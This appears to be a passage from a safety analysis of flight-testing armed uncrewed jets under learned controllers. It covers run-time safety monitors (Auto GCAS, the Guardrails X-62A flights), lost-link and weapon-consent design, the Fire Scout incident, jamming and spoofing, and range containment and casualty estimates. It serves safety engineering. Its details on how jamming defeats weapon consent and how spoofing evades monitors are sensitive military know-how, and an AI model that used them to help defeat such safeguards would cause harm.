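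Hobbs and Li also list the design requirements for Auto GCAS in order of priority: "do no harm, do not interfere, prevent collisions". One reason to put the system's purpose last is that pilots can override it, and one pilot in an earlier study thought a single mistake would lead colleagues to switch it off. Auto GCAS therefore waits until after a human would have pulled up. Its hardware and software also check that a request to manoeuvre is valid before the aircraft carries it out.

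An uncrewed aircraft has no pilot on board to be bothered by early interventions, so its designers could let the safety system act sooner. But the rule against doing harm still matters, because a sudden pull-up could make an uncrewed wingman collide with a fighter flying above it.

Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that a test team at Edwards completed about 1,600 automatic recoveries in 141 flight hours before Auto GCAS entered service. Testers can trigger a safety system deliberately, in this case about 11 times an hour, so they can gather evidence much faster than for a learned controller whose failures are rare and unpredictable. If all 1,600 recoveries worked and were independent, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate would be about 0.2%.

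Auto GCAS is a good precedent for the architecture, but it contains no machine learning and guards against only one hazard. It also supervises pilots who are trying to avoid the ground, and it has had to save an F-16 only about once a year across a fleet of hundreds. A learned controller that scores well by flying close to a limit might trigger its safety system many times in one sortie.

### Working out which states are safe

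An aircraft can be within all its limits when it is already too late to prevent a violation. Hobbs and colleagues' tutorial gives the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour. The car has not hit anything yet, but no driver could stop it in time. A run-time assurance system therefore needs to check whether the aircraft can still avoid breaking a limit, as well as whether it has broken one.

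*Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called Guardrails that calculates this in flight.

1. Engineers write each limit as a safety function *h*(*x*), where *x* is the aircraft's state: its position, height, attitude and so on. The function is zero or positive when the aircraft obeys the limit and negative when it does not. For an altitude floor, *h* is simply the altitude minus the floor. If there are several limits, the system uses the smallest value of *h*.
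2. They choose a backup manoeuvre. They also define a small set of states that are known to be safe, in which the aircraft can remain indefinitely by continuing the backup.
3. Many times a second, the computer predicts the path that the aircraft would follow if the backup began now and ran for *T* seconds.
4. It calculates a margin, *M*. This is the lowest value of *h* anywhere on the predicted path, or a score for the end of the path if that is lower. The score is negative if the path ends outside the known safe set.
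5. If *M* is zero or more, the present state belongs to the implicit safe set, which contains every state from which the backup obeys the limits for *T* seconds and ends somewhere known to be safe. The word "implicit" means that nobody has to map this set in advance, because the computer can test any state by running the prediction.
6. The computer converts *M* into a blending parameter, λ, between 0 and 1. Guardrails uses λ = e^(−β × *M*) when *M* is positive and λ = 1 otherwise. The constant β determines how close to the limit the system begins to act strongly.
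7. The aircraft receives (1 − λ) times the controller's command plus λ times the backup's command.

When λ is near 0, the controller has almost full control of the aircraft. At the edge of the safe set, λ is 1 and the aircraft flies only the backup. The backup is safe from there by definition, so the aircraft cannot leave the set, whatever the controller commands. The proof requires almost no knowledge of the controller, so it could in principle apply to a neural network as well as a person.

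### An altitude floor with numbers

Suppose an uncrewed jet must stay above 10,000 feet and is descending at 300 feet per second. Its backup maneuver is to level the wings and pull up. The jet takes one second to respond, then a pull of a little under 3 g slows the descent by 50 feet per second every second.

The jet loses 300 feet before it responds and another 300² ÷ (2 × 50) = 900 feet while it pulls out, a total of 1,200 feet over seven seconds. *T* must therefore be at least seven seconds. The known safe set is level flight at or above the floor.

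With β at 0.002 per foot, the system would calculate the following values at different heights, assuming the same rate of descent each time.

| Altitude (feet) | *h*: height above floor | Lowest point of backup | *M*: margin | λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14,000 | 4,000 | 12,800 | 2,800 | 0.004 |
| 12,000 | 2,000 | 10,800 | 800 | 0.20 |
| 11,400 | 1,400 | 10,200 | 200 | 0.67 |
| 11,200 | 1,200 | 10,000 | 0 | 1 |
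| 10,800 | 800 | 9,600 | −400 | 1, but too late |

If the learned controller keeps commanding 0.5 g, which would steepen the descent, while the backup commands 3 g, the blended command at 12,000 feet is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 3 = 1 g. At 11,400 feet it is about 2.2 g, and the jet is already pulling out of the descent.

The margin also depends on how fast the jet is descending. At 600 feet per second, it would need 4,200 feet to recover, so the system would have to take over completely at 14,200 feet. A fixed trigger altitude would be either too low for the fast descent or needlessly high for the slow one.

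### The Guardrails flights

Singletary and colleagues tested Guardrails on the X-62A at Edwards between 9 and 20 September 2024, over five flights and 14 test points. A human pilot supplied the commands throughout, although the X-62A can fly under AI control and the paper presents Guardrails as suitable for supervising AI.

The pilot deliberately tried to break three kinds of limit:

- a load between 0.2 and 4 g
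- an altitude between 18,700 and 22,700 feet
- a geofence, the software boundary that the aircraft must not cross.

The backup was a level 180-degree turn, which suits these limits because it takes the aircraft away from the geofence without changing its height. Guardrails enforced the g limits by capping the command.

In the altitude test, the pilot tried to climb through the ceiling and then dive through the floor. The aircraft stayed within both limits, and λ never reached 1, so the pilot always kept some control. When the pilot turned away from a limit, λ fell quickly.

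In the geofence test, the pilot flew straight at the boundary, and Guardrails banked the aircraft until it was flying parallel to the fence. The pilot then tried for about 25 seconds to roll towards the fence, but Guardrails, with λ close to 1, kept the aircraft parallel. Guardrails has to begin such a turn early because the aircraft needs room to complete it. For example, a level turn at 700 feet per second and 60 degrees of bank has a radius of about 8,800 feet, so a jet heading straight for a fence must start turning at least that far away.

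Later tests combined the limits. In one, the pilot turned hard towards the geofence with the nose down, reached the geofence and the altitude floor at about the same time, and pulled up sharply. Guardrails allowed the pull-up but capped the commanded load at 4 g. Another test lasted ten minutes and included several attempts to violate the limits. The aircraft never crossed the geofence or the floor.

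Singletary and colleagues report a 100% success rate over the test points, which is fair for altitude and the geofence but generous for g. The measured load exceeded its limits by fractions of a g because the real aircraft responded in a more complicated way than the model assumed. When the pilot pushed against an altitude limit, the aircraft bounced gently up and down as control shifted between the pilot and the backup. The guardrails also intervened rather far above the altitude floor.

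This is the most relevant public flight evidence for premise 3, because the person giving the commands was trying to defeat the protection. But even if the test points were independent, 14 successes would only establish an upper bound of about 19% on the failure rate. The attacks were also limited to those a pilot would think of. A neural network could reverse its command many times a second or reach combinations of speed and attitude that no test pilot would choose.

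### Switching or blending

The X-62A's safety trips and Auto GCAS switch from one source of commands to another, while Guardrails blends two. The Have Leash test, whose hazards Hobbs and colleagues analysed, was to use a third approach, a filter that looks for the smallest change that would make a command satisfy every limit. The X-62A's safety trips would have been a second layer around that filter.

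Switching is easier to understand and test, since the aircraft is always flying either the controller's command or the backup's. But it can be abrupt, and it may end a test that needed only a small correction. Blending lets an aircraft work near its limits for longer, but testers have to examine the mixed commands. If the controller orders a left turn and the backup a right turn, an equal blend sends the aircraft straight ahead. Blending methods handle this by giving the backup complete control at the edge of the safe set, but the aircraft may get uncomfortably close to that edge first.

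Switching seems better for the first weapons trials because an intervention then visibly stops the test. With blending, a poor controller might look competent because the filter keeps correcting it. A team that uses blending should record λ throughout the flight and treat any unexpected rise as a failed prediction, even if the aircraft broke no limit.

Unlike the Guardrails flights, the 2024 simulations by Molnar and colleagues included a neural network. The network, trained by reinforcement learning, flew the simulated X-62A while another aircraft crossed its path. The safety filter changed the network's commands and avoided the collision, even though engineers had designed the filter using a much simpler model of the aircraft. The network only had to hold height, heading and speed in level flight, so it was a far less demanding test of the filter than a dogfighting agent would be. The neural-network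 simulation did not include a geofence.

One of their simpler simulations shows how a mathematically valid limit can go wrong. The filter could change the aircraft's speed and pitch but not its roll, which the aircraft needed in order to turn. When the aircraft approached a geofence, the filter commanded it to stop in mid-air. This satisfied the equations, but a real jet would have fallen. A redesigned filter that included roll turned the aircraft away.

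### Where the guarantee can fail

The proof that an aircraft will stay in its safe set depends on several assumptions, and a reviewer should ask for evidence for each.

**The model is accurate.** If the jet in the altitude example can slow its descent by only 40 feet per second every second, perhaps because it carries a missile, the pull-out takes 1,125 feet instead of 900. A recovery that starts at 11,200 feet then bottoms out at 9,775 feet, well below the floor. Engineers can add a margin for this, but they have to base it on flight data for the aircraft as loaded.

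Run-time limits depend on accurate sensors. If the altimeter reads 500 feet too high, the jet will bottom out 500 feet lower than predicted while the computer still shows a positive margin. Auto GCAS relies on GPS and stored terrain data, so a wrong position could lead it to check the jet's path against the wrong terrain. Researchers have begun to apply the Simplex idea to perception as well as control, as in *Synergistic Simplex* (2026). Independent sensors are a more established protection.

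**The backup must always be available.** *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* notes that the Simplex guarantee holds only if the backup controller and the decision logic run correctly in every control cycle. An operating system fault could stop both. A similar concern arose after a Taiwanese F-16V that did not yet have Auto GCAS crashed into the sea in January 2026. Many people in Taiwan asked whether the system would have saved the pilot. A former F-16 instructor quoted in NOWnews' *F16V失事2／F-16保命「防撞地系統」是什麼？* (2026) cautioned that Auto GCAS takes its data from the mission computer and cannot act if that computer fails. The air force later said a computer failure could have caused the crash, according to Taipei Times' *F-16 collision avoidance upgrade to begin in July* (2026).

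The aircraft must also be physically able to fly the manoeuvre. A level turn at 75 degrees of bank, an angle the X-62A reached in the Guardrails tests, needs almost 3.9 g and quickly slows the aircraft. If it gets too slow, it can no longer make the turn its safety depends on. The Guardrails model did not predict changes in airspeed, and Singletary and colleagues report that the aircraft lost speed rapidly in some tests.

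**The limits must not conflict.** A wingman may have a geofence on its left, a crewed fighter on its right and the altitude floor just below. Each limit alone leaves several ways to escape, but together they may leave only a climb, which a backup maneuver restricted to level turns can't perform. According to Molnar and colleagues, the general conditions under which limits can be combined safely are an open problem. On a test range, planners can avoid much of this problem by keeping the floor, the geofence and other aircraft far apart.

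Engineers can easily write limits for height, distance and g, but other hazards in flight testing are harder to define. For these, *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing* proposes learning a measure of short-term risk from simulated flights and warning the pilot early enough to abort. Such a warning is useful because its statistical error rate is known if the simulation is sound, but it is weaker than a proof and needs someone to respond.

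### "Do not threaten the wrong aircraft"

Some of the most important rules for a combat aircraft are of this last kind. One example is "do not threaten the wrong aircraft", which engineers might try to write as a safety function.

Before engineers can limit the AI from threatening other aircraft, they have to define a threat. They might require the jet to keep its nose at least 30 degrees away from any aircraft within 20 miles that is not an approved target. But a wingman following its leader points its nose at the leader much of the time, so the limit would trigger in ordinary formation flight. If engineers exempt the leader, the rule no longer protects the crewed aircraft closest to the missile. Whether another pilot feels threatened also depends on things that are hard to measure, such as whether the two countries are at war or whether a radar has just locked on.

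To stop the AI from targeting the wrong aircraft, the monitor also needs to identify each aircraft correctly. Identity is harder to verify than altitude, which comes from an instrument that engineers can check on the ground. It is a judgement based on radar returns, transponder codes, camera images and reports from other aircraft, and the mission autonomy may have made that judgement itself. If the monitor relies on the same judgement, it will not catch a misidentification.

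The Guardrails proof also needs a safety function that changes gradually with the aircraft's state, so that the margin shrinks before it disappears, but a contact's identification can change instantly. If a contact labelled hostile turns out to be an airliner, the function jumps from safe to unsafe with no warning, and the jet may already be pointing a missile at it. It is also unclear what the backup should be, since turning away from one aircraft may point the nose at another.

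A test team can avoid most of these difficulties because it knows who will be in the air. It can give every participating aircraft a tracking device, prohibit the armed jet from pointing at any of them while its firing circuit is live, and stop the test if an unknown aircraft appears. The rule about threats becomes a set of angles, distances and approved boxes of airspace, which a monitor can enforce. This is enough to support premise 3 for one shot over a controlled range, provided that the team lists the limits in the safety case and does not claim that the system blocks every unsafe command. In a war, other aircraft will not carry the test team's trackers, so the same limits would give much less protection.

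## Data links and what the aircraft does when it loses one

Premise 4 is that the aircraft behaves in a known, safe way when it loses its data link. This requires a lost-link procedure, the preset behaviour of an uncrewed aircraft when it loses contact with its operators. Run-time limits aren't enough, because an aircraft that has lost contact can obey every limit and still circle until its fuel runs out.

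### Five links and how they fail

A weapons trial may use five links. The command and control link carries the operator's orders to the aircraft. Telemetry carries readings such as position, fuel and engine temperature back to the test team. A tactical link connects the aircraft to crewed fighters. In October 2026 an F-22 pilot gave a YFQ-44A high-level directives in flight (Stassis, *US Air Force F-22 pilot controls unmanned FQ-44 in flight*, 2026). Some missiles, including the AIM-120, have their own link, which the launching aircraft uses to send updates on the target's position. The termination link carries the range's command to end the flight.

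| Link | Lost | Delayed | Corrupted | Taken over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command and control | Operator cannot redirect the aircraft | Aircraft obeys an order that no longer fits | Aircraft flies a wrong heading or height | Intruder directs the aircraft |
| Telemetry | Team cannot see a fault develop | Team reacts to a situation that has passed | A faulty aircraft looks healthy, or the reverse | Intruder shows the team a false picture |
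| Tactical link | Fighter pilot cannot direct the wingman | Wingman avoids the fighter's old position | Wingman steers by a wrong position | Intruder gives the wingman orders |
| Missile link | Missile flies on towards a predicted position | Missile steers by old target data | Missile heads for the wrong place | Intruder diverts the missile |
| Termination link | Range cannot end the flight on command | Aircraft flies further before it comes down | A real command fails, or noise triggers a false one | Intruder destroys the aircraft |

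Complete silence is the easiest of these faults to handle because a timer can detect it, but a late or corrupted order may look like a good one. When an aircraft is flying at 250 metres per second, a position report half a second old is wrong by 125 metres, which leaves little room for error if a wingman is flying 500 feet (152 metres) from its leader.

Most lost links have ordinary causes. The Range Commanders Council, which sets common standards for American test ranges, published *Range Safety Criteria for Unmanned Air Vehicles* (2001) with a supplement for safety reviewers. The supplement lists radio interference, ground station failures, flight beyond the horizon and masking, in which the aircraft's own body blocks its antenna. Over flat ground, an aircraft at 10,000 feet can reach a ground antenna about 230 kilometres away, but one at 1,000 feet can reach only about 70 kilometres. A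 steep dive far from the ground station can therefore cut the link just when the team most wants to see what is happening. Reviewers should ask for the maximum range of each link separately, including the backups.

### From time-out to landing

For a jet on a test range, a lost-link procedure might work like this:

1. The aircraft's software restarts a timer whenever a valid message arrives. If the timer reaches a set value, the time-out, the software declares the link lost. Until then, the aircraft continues with its last instructions.
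2. Meanwhile it tries to reconnect, perhaps through a backup radio or a second ground station.
3. After the time-out, the aircraft abandons its task and joins a preset route at a preset height. Its transponder, which identifies it to air traffic radar, transmits 7400, the usual code for a lost link.
4. It circles at a holding point, high enough and close enough for a ground antenna to reach it, and keeps trying to reconnect.
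5. After a set period, or when fuel falls to a set level, it flies home and lands itself if it can.
6. If it cannot land safely, it goes to an empty area and ends the flight there.

Even small commercial drones follow the first steps of a lost-link procedure. A manual from the drone maker Skydio describes an aircraft that tries to reconnect during a time-out period the operator sets.

Air traffic controllers need the lost-link plan in advance so that they can move other aircraft out of the way. An American air traffic rule, *Unmanned Aircraft Systems (UAS) Lost Link*, lists the plan's minimum contents as the route, holding points, heights, communications procedures and planned termination points. An aircraft that improvised a better route home might be harder to keep safe than one that followed a route everyone already knew.

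The preset route home can be dangerous. The Range Commanders Council's supplement lists errors in planning the "fly home" route as one cause of aircraft hitting the ground while under control. It tells reviewers to check whether the route home from any point in the test plan crosses mountains, populated areas or airspace boundaries. Planners can also test a route against other traffic. In *Initial Assessment of LC2L Procedures*, NASA researchers flew simulated uncrewed aircraft among the recorded tracks of about 4,700 real flights and counted how many of those flights each simulated aircraft came too close to.

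### How long to wait

At 250 metres per second, an aircraft flies 2.5 kilometres during a 10-second time-out and 15 kilometres during a 60-second one. If it is heading for the range boundary, it then needs another 3.7 kilometres to turn away at 60 degrees of bank.

A short time-out limits this distance but makes the aircraft react to more brief dropouts. Each needless reaction ends a test point and puts the jet into a turn that nobody ordered, possibly beside a crewed fighter. Suppose the link drops ten times an hour, for five seconds on average, and a dropout is equally likely to end in any given second. The share of dropouts that last longer than a time-out of *t* seconds is then e^(−*t*/5).

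| Time-out | Distance flown | Distance including the turn | Needless activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 2.5 km | 6.2 km | 1.4 an hour |
| 20 seconds | 5 km | 8.7 km | One every 5.5 hours |
| 30 seconds | 7.5 km | 11.2 km | One every 40 hours |
| 60 seconds | 15 km | 18.7 km | One every 16,000 hours |

On these figures, lengthening the time-out from 30 to 60 seconds gains little for a test programme that flies a few hours a week, and it uses another 7.5 kilometres of range. But these figures simplify real dropouts. A jet whose antenna is masked throughout a 40-second turn would trigger a 30-second time-out on every such turn, so the team should measure dropouts on unarmed flights before choosing a value.

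One aircraft can also use several time-outs. The weapon system could make itself safe after one second without contact, since doing so unnecessarily causes very little harm, while the aircraft waits 20 seconds before it changes course. The time-out for changing course could shorten as the aircraft nears the boundary.

### The Fire Scout that flew towards Washington

On 2 August 2010 the US Navy was testing an MQ-8B Fire Scout, an uncrewed helicopter, from its air station at Patuxent River in Maryland. The helicopter was supposed to fly a preprogrammed route over nearby Webster Field, according to CBS News' *Unmanned Aircraft Flies into Restricted Airspace*. The ground operators lost contact with it about 75 minutes after take-off (FlightGlobal, 2010). A Navy spokesman quoted in AVweb's *Helicopter Drone Busts Washington Airspace* said a program should then have brought it straight back to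 the airfield to land.

The unmanned Navy helicopter headed roughly north-northwest instead. Flying's *Unmanned Navy Copter Goes Rogue in D.C. Airspace* reports that it flew about 23 miles at 2,000 feet and crossed the outer ring of the restricted airspace around Washington. The Navy said it was about 40 miles from the city.

The operators switched to a second ground control station, restored the link and ordered the helicopter to land at Webster Field. They had been out of contact for about 20 minutes. The Navy had told the civil aviation authorities whose aircraft it was, and the helicopter's transponder was signalling lost communications. Nobody reported a conflict with other traffic. The helicopter's low speed also helped by limiting how far it could fly without contact. A jet flying at 250 metres per second would have covered 300 kilometres in 20 minutes.

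The Navy blamed a "software anomaly" that let the helicopter depart from its preprogrammed procedures. The Register's *ROBOT KILL-CHOPPER GOES ROGUE above Washington DC!* (2010), drawing on Aviation Week, adds that a command apparently arrived just as the lost-link routine was about to start, and the helicopter abandoned the routine. The Navy restricted Fire Scout operations, developed a software fix, and expected to resume flying in early September.

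This sounds like a race condition, in which the result depends on which of two nearly simultaneous events the software handles first. The public accounts do not describe the code, but one possible sequence starts when the timer expires and the software begins to load the route home. A delayed command then arrives, so the software marks the link as healthy and cancels the return. No more commands get through, nothing restarts the timer, and the helicopter stays on its current heading.

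The Fire Scout fleet had flown about 1,000 hours without a similar incident, but those hours were weak evidence about the lost-link routine, which ran only when the link failed. Switching off the transmitter in a test would probably have missed this fault too, because no command would have arrived at the critical moment. If the software is vulnerable for a tenth of a second, and one stray command arrives at a random moment in each ten-second test, a tester needs about 300 attempts for a 95% chance of finding the fault. A tester who suspects a race condition can send commands at chosen moments around the time-out and may find the fault in an afternoon.

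The software that controls the aircraft after it loses its link therefore needs its own safety evidence. The Range Commanders Council's *Range Safety Criteria for Unmanned Aerial Vehicles* (2018) sets this requirement for experimental aircraft on American ranges. A team that relies on a "fly home" routine as a safeguard must show that the routine is reliable, has been through a software hazard analysis and keeps the aircraft inside its assigned airspace.

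### What happens to the weapon

Eleven months before the Fire Scout incident, the US Air Force lost control of an MQ-9 Reaper on a combat mission over Afghanistan. The drone was armed, and repeated attempts to regain control failed, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *F-15E Helped Bring Down Errant MQ-9*. An F-15E pilot shot it down as it approached the border with Tajikistan. The Air Force's announcement, *Reaper crashes in Afghanistan*, gives no cause, so the case is poor evidence about lost-link software. But it shows that an aircraft can keep flying with weapons aboard after its operators lose control, so an armed aircraft needs preset behaviour for its weapons as well as its route.

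If the link drops before anyone has given release consent, the weapon system opens the firing circuit and ignores release commands until a person arms it again over a restored link. The route home should keep the aircraft's nose away from people where possible. After landing, the ground crew should treat the missile as live until they have checked it, because they may have received no telemetry confirming that it is safe.

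Losing the link between consent and firing is harder to handle. Suppose an operator consents to a shot when the jet is eight seconds from its firing position. The link fails at three seconds. At five, the range's radar shows a light aircraft entering the hazard area, and at six the operator cancels, but the cancellation never reaches the jet. The onboard software cannot determine whether the operator still consents, so the expected default is to cancel the pending consent when the link fails.

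Designers can have the ground station repeat the operator's consent to fire several times a second while the operator holds down a switch. The firing circuit closes only if a valid message arrived within the last half-second, so a broken link cancels the shot without any extra logic. The consent must stay cancelled when the link returns, and the weapon system must reject old consent messages still waiting in a radio's memory.

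A launch can be safely cancelled only up to a certain point. A missile may start a one-use battery just before launch, and stopping the sequence after that could leave a partly activated missile attached to the jet. Engineers need to define the last moment at which stopping is safer than continuing, make it as late as they can, and test link failures before and after it.

An aircraft that loses its operator link after firing may still have a working link to the missile. If it turned for home immediately, its radar might lose the target and the missile would stop receiving updates. The missile would then fly towards a predicted position and search with its own radar, which might find something else. Supporting the missile for the remaining seconds before starting the lost-link route may be safer, if the aircraft can do so inside the test range.

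Cancelling a shot needlessly during a trial wastes a test point, but firing one that should have been cancelled could kill someone. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) also favours stopping or asking an operator when a system cannot complete an engagement as intended.

In war, the same default lets the enemy prevent shots by jamming the link, without shooting anything down. If jamming breaks the link at random, once every 15 seconds on average, and a shot needs ten unbroken seconds of contact, only about half of the shots (e^(−10/15), or 51%) will go ahead. A fighter pilot whose wingman does not fire when the link breaks may also be in more danger than without a wingman.

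### Forged commands and false positions

Encryption stops an outsider from reading a message, but with some ciphers the outsider can still alter it. Authentication shows that a message came from someone with the secret key and that nobody has changed it. The ground station calculates a check value from the key and the message, and the aircraft repeats the calculation to check that the values match. A random guess at a 32-bit check value succeeds about once in four billion attempts.

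An attacker could also record a genuine consent message and retransmit it later. The authenticated part of each message therefore needs a timestamp or serial number so that the aircraft can reject old messages. These protections fail if the attacker controls the ground station or has stolen the key, because false commands will then pass every check.

Authentication can also cause a lost link. If somebody loads the wrong key before take-off, or a clock drifts, the aircraft may reject every message even though the signal is strong. The lost-link timer should therefore track valid, recent messages rather than signal strength.

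Encryption does not prevent jamming, and a jammer may also attack satellite navigation. In its supplement, the Range Commanders Council asks whether the return mode depends on GPS and whether the aircraft can fall back on dead reckoning, which estimates position from speed, heading and time. Dead reckoning can keep an aircraft inside a large range for a while, but an undetected wind of 5 metres per second moves it 3 kilometres off course in ten minutes.

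Spoofing, in which an attacker transmits false navigation signals, is worse than jamming because the receiver still appears to work. The aircraft could follow its lost-link procedure perfectly and still arrive in the wrong place. Engineers can compare the satellite position with that of an inertial system, which tracks the aircraft's motion without an outside signal. If the inertial system drifts by 2 kilometres an hour, a spoofing attack that shifts the position no faster than that could go undetected, but it would move the aircraft only about 700 metres off course in 20 minutes. The range's radar provides another check, but the people watching it cannot correct the aircraft without a working link.

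### Breaking the link on purpose

Five links, four kinds of fault and three weapon states (before consent, after consent and after firing) give 60 combinations, not counting variations in timing. A team can run most of these with the real flight computer on the ground, where engineers can delay, alter or repeat messages at precise times.

The first flight tests should use an unarmed aircraft near the middle of the range. Before each test, the team writes down when the aircraft should turn, which route it should join and at what height. The team then switches off its own command transmitter, keeping the termination link and a second ground station ready. It tests the loss of the command and telemetry links separately. If only telemetry fails, the aircraft may still follow commands correctly while the operator sees a frozen display and sends unnecessary corrections.

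Intermittent contact can prevent the lost-link procedure from starting. With a 10-second time-out, a link that repeatedly fails for nine seconds and works for one never triggers the procedure, even though the operator has contact only a tenth of the time. Requiring several seconds of steady contact before the timer resets would fix this, but would also cause more needless activations.

Later flights can add an inert missile and cut the data link after consent but before the simulated launch. Engineers can imitate jamming by injecting noise into the receiver, which is safer than broadcasting it across the range. If they use a real jammer, the range needs to monitor its effects on other users. The Range Commanders Council's 2018 standard calls for monitoring that can detect interference with the test or with any other safety-critical radio link nearby.

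The US Air Force tested the link between the YFQ-44A and its missile before the July 2026 shot. Its account doesn't mention any tests with a broken link, though the Air Force may well have done them. The public record therefore supports premise 4 less strongly than it supports the claim that the links worked.

### An emergency or a normal condition

In a trial, the aircraft should treat a lost link as an emergency and go home, because the team can no longer supervise it and would only have to repeat the flight. In combat, the same rule would let an enemy send every aircraft home by jamming its link. A pilot may also want radio silence in combat, since transmissions can reveal where an aircraft is.

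Mobility Engineering Tech's *How AI And Supervised Autonomy Will Change Combat*, an article arguing the industry's case, describes aircraft that need no permanent connection and transmit in short bursts only when necessary. The US Navy tried a related approach in September 2026. *Navy successfully tests new autonomous aircraft feature aimed at simplifying mission planning* (Ceder, 2026) reports that planners gave an MQ-20 drone a plan setting out what to do and when, and that the drone carried it out. Silence alone does not indicate trouble with an aircraft like this, so it would need agreed times for making contact so that the software could detect a missed one.

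In DefenseScoop's *Air Force preparing for ‘tethered’ and ‘untethered’ CCA drone operations* (2023), Major General Evan Dertien, who commanded the Air Force Test Center, asked whether an aircraft that unexpectedly lost contact should return to base or move to a better place to reconnect. Major General Scott Jobe said that the service was designing CCA to stay effective when jamming kept people out of the loop. In July 2026, however, the US Air Force stated that a human operator keeps command and control "at all times". An operator cannot command an aircraft over a jammed link, so the two positions are compatible only if "effective" means scouting, distracting the enemy or protecting the formation without new weapon releases, or if a person's earlier consent remains valid after the link fails.

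The more cautious approach is to treat flying and firing separately when the link is lost. The aircraft could continue its route and keep its sensors running, while its weapon system cancelled any pending consent to fire. Commanders would lose some chances to fire but keep most of the aircraft's other uses. If they want consent to remain valid after the link is lost, they would have to limit it to a particular target, place and period, and testers would have to show that the aircraft obeys those limits when nobody can correct it.

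The combat version would respond to a lost data link differently from the version flown in trials. If engineers select the response with a software setting, a wrong setting could cause an armed test aircraft to fly on when it should return. Even a hundred successful returns in trial mode would provide little evidence about how the aircraft behaves in combat mode. The programme should therefore test the combat response over a range with inert weapons, and check the setting before every flight.

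## Ranges, geofences and flight termination

Premise 5, containment, is that if all else fails, the aircraft, its debris and its weapon stay inside the hazard area, which the range has cleared of people. Anyone living near the range depends on this premise more than on any other, because it has to hold even after the learned controller, the run-time limits and the data link have all failed.

American ranges share three Range Commanders Council standards on this subject. RCC 323 (2018) covers experimental uncrewed aircraft. RCC 321, *Common Risk Criteria Standards for National Test Ranges* (2023), covers rockets and missiles but excludes uncrewed aircraft. RCC 319, *Flight Termination Systems Commonality Standard* (2025), covers the equipment that ends a flight. A jet that fires a missile seems to need all three, since one set of risk criteria applies to the aircraft and another to the missile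 after launch. The risk criteria are advisory until a range writes them into its own rules, and a range commander can accept a higher risk by documenting the decision.

### Three layers of containment

The geofence usually runs on the aircraft's own computers, which turn the aircraft away when it nears the boundary. This is the cheapest layer to use because the aircraft survives and the test can often continue. But a fault in the navigation, flight computer or control surfaces can disable the geofence when the team needs it.

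An independent monitor is a separate computer, preferably with its own navigation receiver, that checks whether the aircraft is where it should be. If the aircraft is not, the monitor warns the range or commands the flight control software to abandon the test and fly somewhere safe. The monitor can catch a failed geofence, but it works only if the aircraft can still fly.

A flight termination system can work on an aircraft that no longer flies properly because it has its own battery and receiver, and a command path that bypasses the aircraft's computers. Range safety staff operate the console on the ground, so the people running the test do not decide alone whether to sacrifice their aircraft. Nobody can reverse a termination once it has begun.

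The Range Commanders Council requires the flight termination system to work despite any failure elsewhere in the aircraft. An aircraft that flies itself must have at least two ways to end the flight, including a radio link dedicated to termination. Most ranges accept a delay of up to a quarter of a second between the command and the action.

The council suggests that moving an aircraft's control surfaces to force a loss of control may be a better way to terminate its flight than using explosives. The system has to stop the aircraft from gliding as well as shut down its engine, because a jet that glides eight metres forward for each metre it descends could travel 48 kilometres from a height of 6,000 metres.

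### How much room the layers need

Suppose a jet is flying level at 250 metres per second and a height of 6,000 metres, straight towards the edge of the cleared area. If the response takes five seconds to begin, the jet covers 1.25 kilometres in that time. It then makes a level 3 g turn. One g of lift holds the aircraft up, which leaves √(3² − 1²), or about 2.83 g, to bend its path sideways. The turn radius is the speed squared divided by the sideways acceleration:

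250² ÷ (2.83 × 9.81) ≈ 2,250 metres

The jet gets one radius closer to the edge before it is flying parallel to it, so the whole manoeuvre needs about 3.5 kilometres.

Termination needs much more room. Without drag, an object takes √(2 × 6,000 ÷ 9.81), or about 35 seconds, to fall 6,000 metres, and wreckage that keeps its forward speed lands 8.7 kilometres further on. The distance flown during the five-second reaction and the quarter-second delay brings the total to about 10.1 kilometres.

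If the geofence is set to turn the jet 3.5 kilometres from the edge and fails, terminating the flight at that point would drop the wreckage about 6.5 kilometres outside the range. The range therefore needs a termination line 10.1 kilometres inside the edge. The geofence must start turning the jet 3.5 kilometres before that line, or 13.6 kilometres from the edge. On a range 60 kilometres across, this leaves a strip about 33 kilometres wide for the test.

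Drag would considerably shorten the distance the debris travels, but a climb or wind can lengthen it. A jet climbing at 30 degrees when the system terminates its flight would land nearly 11 kilometres further on. A light panel falling at 15 metres per second takes 400 seconds to come down, and a wind of 20 metres per second would carry it 8 kilometres in that time. The termination standard requires debris to stay clear of protected areas even in the worst expected wind.

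The missile may need far more space than the aircraft. One that averages 900 metres per second for a minute travels 54 kilometres, and if it could go in any direction, it could land anywhere in a circle of about 9,200 square kilometres. Feller and Maharik's *Risk Criteria for High-Performance Weapons* gives the area of White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico in the early 1980s as 6,107 square miles (about 15,800 square kilometres), so the circle would fill more than half of it. Israel within its pre-1967 borders covered 8,031 square miles (about 20,800 square kilometres). The paper concludes that small countries cannot rely on empty land alone and have to design their tests differently.

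Planners can shrink the missile's hazard area by restricting where the jet may point when it fires. They can also place a digital target wherever the missile will have the most room. Destroying the aircraft after launch would not stop the missile, so they can give the missile its own termination system, perhaps in the space the warhead would occupy.

RCC 323 directs ranges to verify that the cleared area stays clear, either by monitoring the ground or by fencing people out, and to check that they can watch the airspace. Under RCC 321, a range must not proceed if it knows that an uninvolved aircraft is inside the hazard volume, the airspace where the chance of a dangerous debris strike exceeds one in a million.

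### Calculating expected casualties

If a range can't contain every hazard, its analysts estimate how many people a test would hurt on average. The simplest method multiplies the same three quantities as the earlier estimate of deaths from a crashing prototype:

expected casualties = probability of failure × people per unit area × casualty area

The casualty area is the ground where the debris would seriously injure or kill someone. A full analysis adds up the results for every kind of failure and every place the debris might land.

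Suppose a missile has a 1% chance of landing outside the cleared area, where ten people live per square kilometre. If its casualty area is 500 square metres, or 0.0005 square kilometres, the expected number of casualties per shot is 0.01 × 10 × 0.0005 = 0.00005, or one casualty per 20,000 shots on average.

The Range Commanders Council sets these limits for each mission. A casualty means a serious injury or death.

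| People at risk | Chance for any one person | Expected casualties in the whole group |
|---|---|---|
| General public | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| People essential to the mission | 1 in 100,000 | 3 in 10,000 |

The example's estimated risk is half the group limit for the public. Because that is more than a third of the limit, analysts must also calculate the uncertainty before the range can approve it. The council warns that 90% confidence bounds for rocket launches can span several orders of magnitude, so the true risk could be well over the limit.

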